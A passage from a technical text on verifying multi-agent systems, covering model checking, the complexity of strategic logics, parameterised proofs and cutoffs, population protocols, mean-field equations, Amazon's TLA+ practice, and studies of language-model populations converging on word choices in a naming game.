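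Bounded checking covers only runs up to a chosen length, so it is good at finding bugs that show up early. With a limit of three meetings, it would miss the minority's win above, which takes four. A single A facing 999 Bs needs 1,998 meetings to win, so the limit must be at least that high to find it.

Raising the step limit can lengthen a check more than adding agents does. When De Nicola and colleagues checked the four-state rules with ten agents, going from 20 steps to 30 raised the time from 72 seconds to 12,718. The 30-step check took 8,498 seconds with five agents, so doubling the number of agents increased the time by only about 50%. Still, bounded checking was the only method that gave them useful results on the flocking model. Tools that tried to cover runs of any length raised false alarms, gave inconclusive answers or never finished.

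### Checking one contract at a time

Contracts can remove the need to check the joint states. Suppose a registrar's record can be empty, A or B, and each of 1,000 writers can have written nothing, a file in A or a file in B. Together they have 3¹⁰⁰¹ joint states. But checking a writer's contract involves only one writer and the record, which have nine combinations. If all the writers run the same code, one check covers them all, and a second covers the registrar.

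Finding contracts that are strong enough can be the hardest part. Under the pairwise rules, for example, each agent can guarantee that it never jumps straight from A to B, but it can't guarantee agreement, because that depends on whom the other agents meet.

Dantas and colleagues describe a tool that applies this piecemeal approach to agent workflows and checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, as long as the workflow is finite and fixed in advance.

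### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Suppose a checker receives a list of agents with their individual states and rules, and a formula in CTL, a standard temporal logic. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga report in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* that deciding whether the formula holds is PSPACE-complete. The memory required grows only polynomially with the input, but the problem is as hard as any other with this property. The modest memory requirement is plausible because one joint state of 100 agents takes only 100 letters to write down. No known method always avoids exponential growth in running time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

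Other questions concern what some of the agents can force. If agents may choose their own formats, can agents 1 and 2 keep the team from settling on B, whatever agent 3 does? They can, because agent 1 can simply hold on to A. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) writes this claim as

⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G not all-B.

Such formulas are useful for a team that might contain saboteurs.

The time needed to check an ATL formula grows in proportion to the size of the game multiplied by the length of the formula. Van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge point out in *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* that this result assumes a complete list of states and a fixed number of agents. The list grows exponentially with the number of agents. Jamroga and Dix make a similar point in *Model Checking Abilities of Agents* about the size of the game, which also includes the agents' combined moves. If each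 of 100 agents has two options, a single state has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of moves, or about 10³⁰.

A program can avoid storing the moves by calculating them as needed, but the problem stays hard. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008), in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, worked out its exact complexity when the number of agents can vary. It is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class that includes many scheduling and routing puzzles. For compact descriptions like those real tools read, van der Hoek and colleagues prove that ATL checking is EXPTIME-complete, which means that any algorithm for it needs exponential time on the hardest inputs.

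Agents in a real team usually see only part of the state. If they also remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can answer every ATL question about them. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) proves this with a game for just three agents.

The proof starts from any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and builds a game in which agents 1 and 2 must avoid an error state forever. Agent 3 chooses between branches of the game, some of which stand for cells of the machine's tape. Agent 1 can't tell certain neighbouring branches apart, and agent 2 can't tell certain others apart, so each must make the same move in both. This forces them to pass information from cell to cell exactly as the machine would. They can avoid the error forever if and only if the machine never halts, and no algorithm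 can decide for every machine whether it halts.

The theorem is about whether a winning strategy exists. If the rules are already fixed and the system has finitely many states, a checker can always find the answer in principle. Language-model agents resemble the agents in the theorem because they have private information and long transcripts, but the theorem also needs unlimited memory, and a language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once.

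Some cases with perfect memory are decidable too. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) show this in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* for agents with hierarchical observation, meaning they can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. A planner with a single worker could fit this pattern, but two workers with separate private notes would not.

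If the agents have no memory of the past, the problem is decidable, but its difficulty depends on how the system is described. Bulling and colleagues report that it is PSPACE-complete for one compact form of description. This is easier than the same problem for agents that see everything, because agents with less information have fewer strategies to search. For another compact form, *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the complexity as P^NEXP, a class that includes every problem solvable in exponential time. This corrects an earlier result, so anyone quoting a complexity class should check the form of the input and the date of the result.

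These are all worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular team is hard to check. A thousand format agents are easy to check, even though the general problem is PSPACE-complete, because their symmetry leaves only half a million configurations. Bulling and colleagues note that the formulas people want to check in practice are a small part of what these logics can express. But the results make it very unlikely that a tool could quickly check every team against every formula, and for ATL they rule it out.

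### TLA+ at Amazon Web Services

Amazon's cloud division has used model checking on designs whose full state space is far too large to explore. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) reports that seven Amazon teams had used the specification language TLA+ on ten large systems. They aimed to capture the essence of a design in a few hundred lines, leaving out most of the code's detail.

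One of these systems was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. In a couple of weeks, an engineer learned TLA+ and specified the parts that copy data and recover from faults. The model checker, running on ten eight-core machines, found a bug that could lose data. The shortest trace leading to the bug had 35 steps, mixing failures and recoveries with other processing. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed the bug.

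In another case, the engineers already knew about a bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. The checker found it in seconds. It then showed that a different sequence of events could still cause the problem, even with the fix the team had designed and reviewed.

The method has since spread, and Amazon Web Services slides from 2023 mention more than 100 TLA+ models in the company's code. The 2015 article says that engineers could get useful results after two or three weeks, but Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many later struggled with TLA+. Amazon therefore also uses P, in which engineers describe a system as machines that send each other messages. Modelling in P and TLA+ helped one database team reduce a distributed commit from two network round trips to one and a half without weakening its safety properties.

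An agent harness has similar parts, such as locks, task queues and rules for merging changes, so the Amazon work is encouraging evidence that engineers could check one. But the Amazon engineers checked designs, and they acknowledged in the 2015 article that they did not know whether the running code matched them. They also checked systems of a limited size. For one part of DynamoDB, they chose an instance "sufficiently large" to give them high confidence, but they were using engineering judgement and had not proved that the design would work in larger systems.

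## Proving a property for every number of agents

Parameterised verification proves that a property holds for any number of agents, whereas checking a team of 1,000 format agents leaves a team of 1,001 unverified. For the format rules, such a proof fits in a paragraph.

### A complete proof for the format rules

If at least one agent starts with a format, some agent always holds one, and some sequence of at most n meetings then leads to agreement. Let a, b and u be the numbers of agents that hold A, hold B and are undecided, and suppose a ≥ b (if not, swap the letters). An agent that holds A can convert all the others to A in 2b + u meetings, two for each agent that holds B and one for each undecided agent. Since b ≤ a, this is at most a + b + u = n. With random pairing, the team therefore agrees with probability one, by the same reasoning as for four agents.

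The proof still doesn't show which format will win or give a useful estimate of how long agreement will take.

It also assumes that every agent follows the rules. Suppose one agent always holds A instead. The team can still reach all-A from every state, and all-B is no longer final, so the team converges to A with probability one for every n. This makes the outcome predictable, but a large team that starts with B may keep B for a very long time before it switches.

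If we add an agent that always holds B, at least one agent still holds a format at all times, but the team can never agree, because no sequence of meetings can make the new agent agree with the one that always holds A. With three agents, the obedient one keeps changing state forever and spends a third of its time in each of its three states.

### Why no program can do this for every team

Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no program can take any rules and any formula and always determine correctly whether the formula holds for every n. For a fixed n, a model checker can in principle always finish, but there are infinitely many teams to check when n can be any number.

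*Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, describes the usual way to prove results of this kind, which is to make a team of simple agents act as a computer called a two-counter machine. Its program can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, or test whether a counter is zero, and these operations are enough to carry out any computation.

One agent, the controller, keeps track of the next instruction. The other n agents store the counters. For instance, each can carry a mark for either counter, and a counter's value is the number of agents with its mark. To add one to a counter, the controller gets an unmarked agent to mark itself. A counter grows by at most one per step, so n agents have room for at least n steps of the program.

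Suppose the specification forbids the controller from ever reaching the instruction "halt". If the program halts, some large enough team violates the specification; otherwise, no team does. A procedure that could check the specification for every n could therefore decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

The construction also shows that checking small teams can be misleading. If a program counts to a million and then halts, every team with fewer than a million storage agents runs out of storage and never breaks the specification. An engineer could check all of those sizes and still deploy a larger team that fails.

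One can still prove a property of particular rules, or write a program that works for a restricted class of teams.

### How the agents communicate

Esparza (2014), in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, gives another version of the proof, in which each agent plays one cell of a Turing machine's tape and exchanges messages with its left and right neighbours. The agents need numbers for this, or they wouldn't know who their neighbours are. If they have no numbers and all run the same small program, some of the questions become decidable:

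| How the agents communicate | Ruling out a bad state for every n | Proving progress for every n |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between numbered neighbours | No general method | No general method |
| Broadcasts to all the others | Possible, at an extreme cost in the worst case | No general method |
| Meetings between any two agents | Possible | Possible |

The test for zero explains much of the difference. To run a two-counter machine, the controller must be able to confirm that no agent carries a certain mark. In a ring, it can do this by sending a message around to check every agent. If agents only meet in pairs, the controller can't confirm it, because it may not have met the marked agent yet.

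A shared store with a lock, like the task file at Cursor, is between broadcasts and meetings in how hard it is to verify. Ruling out a bad state is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed for the check can grow exponentially with the size of one agent's program.

Esparza also considers whether a crowd of identical agents can produce a leader. It can if the agents use broadcasts or a lock, because the first agent to broadcast or take the lock becomes the leader. This doesn't work if agents interact only in pairs, since any number of other agents may make the same move right after the first. A team that interacts only in pairs and needs a leader, such as a registrar, must therefore start with one.

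### Cutoffs

A cutoff is a population size large enough that if a property holds up to that size, it also holds for every larger one. In a token ring, a well-known case, agents pass a token around a ring, and only the agent holding it may, for example, edit a shared file. Bloem and colleagues report that Emerson and Namjoshi found cutoffs of between 2 and 5 for such rings. The cutoff depends on the formula being checked but not on the program the agents run, so checking rings of up to five agents can show whether a property holds for a ring of five thousand.

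A property can be proved for every ring size because an agent learns nothing from the token except that it has come back. For any one or two agents, a longer ring only means a longer wait for the token. The formula must not depend on the length of that wait, so *Parameterized model checking of token-passing systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2014) states the result for a logic without the "in the next step" operator.

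If the token can carry a value, the problem becomes undecidable again. A token that carried the team's format, A or B, would be more useful than a blank one, but Emerson and Namjoshi's cutoffs wouldn't apply to it, so that protocol would need a separate proof of correctness.

Other cutoffs grow with the number of states in the agent's program. In a guarded protocol, an agent checks the states of the others before it moves. If agents with Q states can check only whether some other agent is in a given state, the cutoff is Q + 2. If they can check only whether all the others are in given states, the cutoff is 2Q + 1, under some further restrictions.

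A team might reasonably want its agents to use both kinds of question, as in the rules "adopt A if some agent holds A" and "publish only if all the others hold A". Proving a property for every number of agents is then undecidable in general.

### Recording only whether a state is empty

Another way to remove n is to record only whether each state has any agents, rather than how many. Under the format rules, a team of any size then has 2³ − 1 = 7 possible descriptions, from "only A" to "A, B and U".

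When an agent leaves a state, this small model has to allow both for the state now being empty and for other agents remaining there. Every run of every real team then matches some run of the small model, so a formula that holds in all runs of the small model holds for every n.

Formulas about individual agents need a little more detail, so the method tracks a few agents individually and treats the rest as a group. Two tracked agents are enough to check agreement, because a finite team agrees permanently exactly when every pair in it does. All the agents follow the same rules, so agents 1 and 2 can represent any pair. The resulting model has at most 3 × 3 × 7 = 63 states.

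If the formula fails in the small model, it may still hold for real teams, because the small model also has runs that no real team could have. For instance, its agents can give up B one after another forever without B ever becoming empty, whereas a team of 1,000 would run out of agents holding B. Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, warn that for this reason their method can't verify opinion formation, in which agents settle on one of several options. They cite a separate method built only for opinion formation. The format example is a problem of this type.

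### Robot swarms of any size

Much of the practical work comes from Imperial College London, where researchers wanted guarantees for robot swarms whose size nobody knows in advance. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) studies the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together. A robot counts as connected if it has enough neighbours within range. If it loses its connection, it turns round. When it is connected again, it makes a random 90-degree turn and carries on. The specification required every robot to know that it will be connected infinitely often.

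The property's failure in the small model was inconclusive, so the tool looked for a cutoff and found one at three robots after about nine minutes. The property held for two robots but failed for three, and therefore for every larger swarm.

In the counterexample, two robots set off east and one sets off west. The pair stays connected. The third robot detects that it is alone, turns round and heads east, but all the robots move at the same speed, so it never catches up.

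A larger swarm could plausibly have done better, since a lost robot would have more others to run into. Checking one size at a time couldn't have shown whether larger swarms do better, because the tool timed out at seven robots.

### How many agents may be faulty

In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio started the swarm in a more favourable state, with the robots connected and at least one facing each direction. Some robots could then develop faults, such as getting stuck in one direction or failing to detect a neighbour. In swarms of any size, the healthy robots still met the specification when one robot in four was faulty, but not when one in three was.

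Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, had a tool work out the breaking point by itself:

| System | Cutoff | Faulty share at which the property fails | Time | Time when trying each share in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains sharing a tunnel | 3 | 33% | 1 second | 1 second |
| Robots carrying an object together | 2 | 50% | 16 seconds | 36 seconds |
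| Alpha algorithm | 4 | 33% | 986 seconds | 1,980 seconds |

The tool was only about twice as fast on the two robot examples, by the paper's own timings, although the paper describes it as an order of magnitude faster.

The theorem behind the tool guarantees the property for every team size only if the faulty share is more than 1/d below the reported percentage, where d is a precision setting that the researchers set equal to the cutoff. For the alpha algorithm, it guarantees the property only for faulty shares below about 8% (33% − 25%). For the trains and the carrying robots, it gives no guarantee. A higher d would give a stronger guarantee but would take longer.

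### Adding probabilities

In 2019, Lomuscio and Pirovano studied robots that search for food. A resting robot starts searching with probability 0.5, and a searching robot finds food with probability 0.3 at each step. Their tool calculated upper limits that hold for any number of robots. For example, the swarm has at most a 50% chance of bringing home two units of food in fewer than six steps.

A swarm of a million robots does no better because only one robot acts at each step. A bigger swarm would take more steps per minute, so the limit gives little idea of how long a real swarm would take.

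A longer version of this work, Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, allows several types of robot. In one example, robots move along a track and should stop between 19 and 21 units from the start. Some have a sensor, which can be wrong by up to two units either way. These robots stop when their sensor reads 20 or more, then signal the robots without sensors to stop.

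Here, adding robots makes the result worse. At 18 units, each sensor has a one-in-five chance of reading 20, so a single robot with a sensor signals too early 20% of the time. With seven, at least one signals too early 79% of the time (1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.79), and with a thousand, an early signal is almost certain. The small model covers teams of every size, so it gave a worst-case probability of 1.

### The size from which a property holds

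Some properties should fail for small teams and hold for large ones. An emergence threshold is a team size at and above which such a property always holds. An engineer can use a cutoff to decide how many sizes to check, and a threshold to decide how many agents to deploy. The limits on faulty agents in agreement protocols can be read as thresholds. If a protocol needs n ≥ 2f + 1 agents to survive f crashes, the threshold for surviving one crash is three agents.

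Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, calculated thresholds for agents that contain a neural network. Their agents guard a colony. In each round, an agent that guards loses 2 health points and one that rests gains 1, up to a maximum of 4. If nobody guards, every agent loses 3. A small network, with two hidden layers of four neurons, determines whether an agent volunteers to guard, and ordinary rules determine the rest.

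All the agents start with 3 points. If one agent guards in each round, the game can go like this:

| Round | Health of two agents | Health of three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| 1 | 1, 4 | 1, 4, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 3 | 3, 3, 2 |
| 4 | | 1, 4, 3 |
| 5 | | 2, 2, 4 |

Two agents together lose at least one point every round, so one of them must soon die, but three agents can break even by taking turns. The tool's results match this reasoning. Two agents can both survive for two rounds but not three, and the threshold for surviving three, four or five rounds is three agents.

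But this only means that the agents survive in at least one run. The researchers also checked whether the agents survive in every run. That property failed after a single round, and no number of agents can guarantee the colony's survival, because volunteers may still choose to rest.

The network makes this study the closest of the group to modern AI agents, though a language model is vastly larger. The method is complete, meaning it always determines whether a property holds, but only for properties over a fixed number of rounds. The agents also can't see how many of them took an action in a round, only whether someone did.

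The running times show how small all these systems are:

| System | Largest or slowest case completed | Time | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha algorithm (Kouvaros and Lomuscio) | 5 robots | 197 seconds | A 5-by-5 grid without collision avoidance; the search for a cutoff may never end |
| Food search (Lomuscio and Pirovano) | Small model with 604,125 states | 140 seconds to build | A failed check is inconclusive |
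| Robots on a track (Lomuscio and Pirovano) | 7 robots with sensors, 15.7 million states | About 16 minutes | A failed check of the small model is inconclusive |
| Guarding game (Kouvaros and colleagues) | Small model with 3 named agents, 5 rounds | About 37 minutes | Fixed number of rounds |

For the alpha algorithm, the paper gives 177,243 states for three robots and 2.76 × 10³⁴ for five. The increase is so large that the two figures may not be counts of the same thing.

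### Population protocols

The format rules are a population protocol, and researchers have worked out how hard it is to check such protocols for every number of agents. They call a protocol well-specified if it is convergent and predictable, meaning that from every starting state, every fair run ends in agreement on a value that depends only on that state.

*Population Protocols* (2021) reports that an algorithm can decide this for all population sizes at once. The algorithm would reject the format rules because they can lead from ABB to either AAA or BBB.

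The algorithm is of little practical use, because the problem is at least as hard as reachability in Petri nets. A Petri net is a set of counters with rules for raising and lowering them. Here, each counter holds the number of agents in one state. The reachability problem is to decide whether the rules can turn one set of counts into another. *Verification of Population Protocols with Unordered Data* (2024) cites a 2021 proof by Czerwiński and Orlikowski that this problem is Ackermann-complete. The worst-case running time therefore grows like the Ackermann function, whose value at (4, 2) has 19,729 digits.

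Restricting the rules can avoid this cost. In an immediate observation protocol, one agent observes another and only the observer changes. *Verification of Immediate Observation Population Protocols* (Esparza, 2018) shows that these protocols can be checked in exponential space. The format rules belong to this class, since only the second agent of a pair can change. Exponential space is still a lot, but the amount depends on the size of the rules, and a protocol with three states is very small.

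It also helps to look for quantities that never change. Four-state rules of the kind that De Nicola and colleagues checked for particular team sizes have one. Every agent holds A or B, and is either committed to its format or only leaning towards it. Everyone starts out committed. There are two rules:

- When a committed A meets a committed B, both keep their formats but become leaning.
- When a committed agent meets a leaning agent with the other format, the leaning agent switches.

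Let D be the number of committed As minus the number of committed Bs. Only the first rule changes these numbers, and it lowers both by one, so D never changes. If three agents start with A and one with B, then D is always 2, so at least two committed As always remain and the team can never agree on B.

It can always still agree on A. The remaining committed Bs can meet committed As until none are left, and the committed As can then win over every leaning B. This takes fewer than 2n meetings, and afterwards no rule applies. With random pairing, the initial majority therefore wins with probability one, for every n, even if its lead is a single agent. (A tie needs an extra rule.)

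These rules give both convergence and predictability, and the key step in the proof is an equation that a computer could find. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Population Protocols*, Blondin, Esparza and colleagues (2017) identified a class of protocols that can be checked entirely by solving linear constraints. Their software was the first that could automatically prove a protocol well-specified for all of its infinitely many inputs. Designers who stay within this class can still compute anything that a well-specified protocol can.

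A trap is a group of states that can't become empty once an agent is in it. The invariant of the format rules, that some agent always holds a format, is an example. *Abduction of trap invariants in parameterized systems* (2021) describes a method that finds traps automatically and uses them to prove safety for any number of processes. The last step is undecidable in general, but automatic theorem provers completed it for a collection of non-trivial examples. The resulting sets of invariants can be small and readable, so a person can check them too.

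*Symmetric Proofs of Parameterized Programs* (2026) presents a method for verifying programs whose data has no size limit, such as file systems and device drivers. Such programs are closer to the code of a real harness than a robot with a handful of states is. But the method covers only safety properties, in particular those whose violation shows up in a single thread, and it is certain to give an answer only under extra conditions.

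### What the cost depends on once n is gone

Automatic methods have succeeded mostly on systems with one or two types of agent, a small finite set of rules for each type, and a regular pattern of interaction, such as a ring, a shared environment or meetings between any two agents. Within those limits, the difficulty of verification no longer depends on the number of agents, but it still depends heavily on how complex a single agent is.

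In the food-search study, the small model had 1,240 states when food was at most one step away and robots gave up after one step of searching. It had 604,125 states when food was up to four steps away and robots searched for three steps. When the food was moved one step further, the tool ran out of time.

Memory has the same effect. A format agent that also remembers the last ten proposals has 3,072 states. Even a model that records only which states are occupied has 2³⁰⁷² − 1 possible descriptions, or about 10⁹²⁵. A registrar with any number of identical writers stays within the limits, provided each writer chooses its format based only on the record.

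## Predicting a large population from its averages

A thousand format agents that each remember their last ten proposals have too many configurations for a computer to list. A chemist has the same problem with the molecules in a flask and tracks concentrations instead. The equivalent for agents is the share of the population in each state. The number of shares depends on how many states an agent can have, here 3,072, and not on how many agents there are. Mathematicians call this description a mean-field limit, and it becomes exact only as the number of agents goes to infinity.

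### Equations for the format rules

Write a, b and u for the shares of agents that hold A, hold B and are undecided. In a random meeting, the chance that the first agent holds A and the second is undecided is au, and the team then gains one A. The chance that the first holds B and the second holds A is ab, and the team then loses one. On average, a meeting therefore changes the number of As by au − ab. If n meetings count as one unit of time, the shares change at the rates

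a′ = a(u − b)

b′ = b(u − a)

with u = 1 − a − b. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the rate at which A's lead changes:

(a − b)′ = u(a − b).

Whichever format is ahead pulls further ahead for as long as anyone is undecided. When an A and a B meet, each is equally likely to lose its format, but the undecided agent this creates is more likely to meet a supporter of the larger side next. A computer can solve the equations step by step. From a start of 51% against 49%, they give:

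| Time (meetings ÷ n) | A | B | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 49.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 36.5% | 30.7% | 32.8% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| 12 | 72.5% | 7.3% | 20.2% |
| 16 | 97.1% | 0.3% | 2.5% |

In the first quarter of this run, A loses more than 25% of its supporters and a third of the team is left without a format, so an engineer watching might think the run was failing.

The shares stop changing at four points. Two are all-A and all-B, and the team returns to these after a small disturbance. At the third, every agent is undecided, but a tiny share of decided agents would grow. The fourth has a third of the agents in each state. According to the equations, a perfectly balanced team moves to this point and stays there, but any lead of A over B, or B over A, grows from there by about 40% per unit of time.

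### Fifty-one against forty-nine

The equations predict the same outcome from a 51–49 percent split whatever the number of agents, but in real teams the outcome also depends on size. Among 100 agents, the majority leads by two, and a few chance meetings can erase that lead. Among a million, it leads by 20,000, which chance is much less likely to erase.

Adding the randomness of individual meetings to the equations gives an estimate of how much this matters. Each meeting that changes anything moves the lead up or down by one, and early moves have the most effect because the rules then amplify them. For a nearly even start, the combined effect is the same as adding a random error with a standard deviation of √n to the initial lead and letting the larger side win.

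| Agents | Lead | √n | √(n log n) | Estimated chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 21 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 303 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,717 | Almost 100% |

The estimate is rough, but it is close even for tiny teams. For three As against one B, it gives 84%, and the exact answer is 87.5%.

The theorems support the same conclusion. The original proof by Angluin and colleagues requires a lead much larger than √n × log n, which is about 13,800 for a million agents. According to *A stable majority population protocol using logarithmic time and states* (2020), a later analysis by Condon and colleagues lowered this to √(n log n). A lead of 20,000 among a million agents is above both thresholds, and a lead of two among 100 agents is far below both. Neither theorem gives a percentage for a particular team. *Using Three States for Binary Consensus on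 Complete Graphs* (Perron, Vasudevan and Vojnovic, 2009) shows that with three states the chance of the wrong outcome falls exponentially as the number of agents grows.

A larger population helps because the rules amplify a lead, which not all rules do. Suppose instead that the second agent in a meeting copies the first. A then gains and loses supporters at the same rate, so a′ = ab − ab = 0, and the lead drifts at random until one side wins. Perron and colleagues note that the chance of the wrong outcome then equals the minority's initial share. Starting from a 51–49 split, that chance is 49%, whether there are a hundred agents or a million.

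### When the averages can be trusted

The equations rest on a theorem. For any fixed time span and any margin of error, the chance that the real shares differ from the equations' predictions by more than that margin during that span goes to zero as n grows. One standard source is Kurtz's *Approximation of Population Processes* (1981), which Angluin and colleagues cite. Agent teams can violate each of the theorem's conditions.

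The population must consist of many similar agents. It may contain several kinds, such as planners and workers, if each kind is numerous, but the behavior of a single registrar, or of a single agent that always holds A, doesn't average out. The share of an agent that always holds A is 1/n, which goes to zero in the limit, so the equations predict that a team holding B will keep it. But every finite team with such an agent eventually ends at all-A. The agents' random choices must also be independent. If all the agents read the same misleading page, a larger team won't cancel the error.

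Agents must also mix at random. If two groups work in separate folders and rarely meet, one can settle on A and the other on B, even though the equations for the whole team predict that all the agents will settle on the same option.

Each agent's memory must be bounded, so that all agents share a fixed list of possible states. When agents keep transcripts as long as a coding agent's, almost every possible state has either one agent in it or none. The rules must also stay the same as the team grows.

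The last condition is that the prediction covers only a limited time span. The equations predict that an exact three-way tie will last forever. In a real team of a million agents, chance creates a lead of about one in a thousand, and the rules amplify it until one format clearly dominates after roughly 20 units of time. Rare events also become likely if the team runs for long enough. Angluin and colleagues show that a few agents behaving arbitrarily can eventually leave all the agents that follow the rules undecided, although this takes exponentially long on average.

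These gaps also affect the proofs. Angluin and colleagues explain that they could not derive their result from the limit equations, partly because much of the interesting behaviour happens when one format is nearly extinct or the two are almost tied, which is when single agents matter.

### Language models play a naming game

A programmer wrote the format rules, but nobody wrote the rules by which a language model picks a word, so they have to be measured. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measures them for a naming game. A program pairs two agents at random, and each picks one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its last five games and doesn't mention the wider population.

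An agent that remembers five games has 1,365 possible histories, including the shorter ones from before it has played five games. The researchers gave each model these histories as prompts and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. The resulting table is the agent's policy. A simulation can look up these probabilities instead of running the model, which makes populations of 10,000 practical to simulate.

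Nearly all the findings about populations come from such simulations, not from language models playing against each other. In the preprint, Flint and colleagues checked the shortcut using Phi-4 with a three-game memory. They ran the model 1,000 times on each of 64 histories. Its answers differed significantly from the table for four histories, and chance would produce about three such differences. They also compared whole simulated populations with direct runs in three cases, using 20 or 50 direct runs per population size, and the results agreed closely.

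The study covered four models (Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B) and eleven pairs of socially loaded words. Both GPT-4o and Llama produced these three effects in populations of 24:

| Effect | Word pair | An agent before its first game | What the population favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified preference | American, Mexican | Leans towards "Mexican" | "Mexican", more strongly |
| Induced preference | White, African | Has no preference | "African" |
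| Reversed preference | straight, gay | Leans towards "straight" | "gay" |

Testing one agent is therefore a poor way to predict the group, and the result for another model doesn't help much either. For the pair "her" and "his", agents of all four models started with nearly identical tendencies, but the Phi-4 and QwQ populations converged on "her" and the GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his".

As the populations grew, the outcomes became more certain. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet this is how often the populations that agreed chose "African":

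| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% |

In small populations, a few lucky early matches fill most agents' memories with one word. In large ones, these chance matches average out, and the agents' policy determines which word wins. The population size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents (Llama with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ with "Black" and "White"). A trial with 100 agents could therefore be conclusive for one pair of words but nearly useless for another.

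Group size can change which word the group favours. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only with six or more agents. City St George's, the London university where Flint works, concludes in its account of the study that testers have to try a range of group sizes.

### Why the large populations settle, and why some don't

Flint and colleagues wrote down the mean-field equations for their game, one for each possible history:

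xₖ′ = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

Here xₖ is the share of agents with history k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with history i has history k after playing one with history j. The first term counts agents that leave history k, and the second counts those that arrive. Full agreement on either word is a fixed point if agents that have seen only that word always repeat it.

To find out whether agreement would last, the researchers calculated whether small deviations from it grow or shrink. Agreement is stable if every kind of small deviation shrinks. In most cases, agreement was stable either on the winning word alone or on both words. The preprint's figures show that with GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven pairs. When both are stable, the winner depends on where the population starts. The simulated agents all began with empty memories, and from there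 the equations lead to one particular word. If their memories had been full of the other word at the start, they would have kept it. A prediction that the population will choose A must therefore specify that the agents start with empty memories.

With two word pairs, Llama populations converged less often beyond a certain size. For "less" and "more", both agreements were unstable, so large populations moved away from either one and kept using a mixture. For "old" and "young", one agreement was unstable and the other was borderline. QwQ showed the opposite pattern with "husband" and "wife". A few runs with small populations failed to agree, but large populations agreed reliably. Agents that learn as they interact can also fail to settle for other reasons.

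The limit theorem holds for any policy that meets its conditions, but the policies were measured on particular models with a particular prompt. The prompt made the models answer before giving reasons, so a model that thinks before it chooses could have a different policy. In a further check where agents exchanged short justifications, larger groups still developed stronger preferences, but the researchers have not fully tested whether reversals persist in that setting.

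### Agreement on what the members disfavour

The format rules need only a small change to produce a reversal. Suppose each agent starts with A with probability 60% and with B otherwise. An agent with A gives it up whenever the first agent in a meeting holds B, as before, but an agent with B gives it up only half the time. The equations become

a′ = a(u − b)

b′ = b(u − a/2).

The ratio a/b now grows only if a/2 is larger than b, so A needs more than twice as many supporters as B. A large team starts close to 60–40, so it almost certainly ends at all-B.

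A single agent picks A 60% of the time. In a team of two, A still wins 52% of the time, but as the team grows its chances fall towards zero. Agents make their first choices the same way at every team size. How readily they abandon those choices decides the outcome in a large team, and asking one agent for its preference doesn't reveal this. Flint and colleagues also think the reversals in their study arise from how agents respond to accumulated memories, although their agents' policies are more complicated than this one.

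A large team can thus converge predictably on something that most of its members would have rejected on their own. Someone who knows the policy can predict the result correctly nearly every time. If the customer can only read A, this combination is especially bad because the team will reliably deliver the wrong format.

We don't know how often this happens in practical work. Nobody has measured the same effect for file formats or database designs, and Flint and colleagues chose word pairs that were likely to expose bias. They claim that the groups departed from their own members' preferences, but not that they departed from human values.

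### When every agent sees the whole group

In the naming game, an agent's prompt is the same length in a team of ten as in a team of 10,000. In De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, the prompt grew with the group because it listed every other agent's choice. The agents had no memory. At each step, one of them saw which of two options each of the others supported and then chose for itself. The prompt contained no instruction to agree and no reward for agreeing. The options were meaningless letters, which the researchers swapped at random to cancel any preference, and every group started evenly split.

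Let m be one option's lead as a fraction of the group, from −1 to 1. The chance that an agent chose that option closely followed an S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

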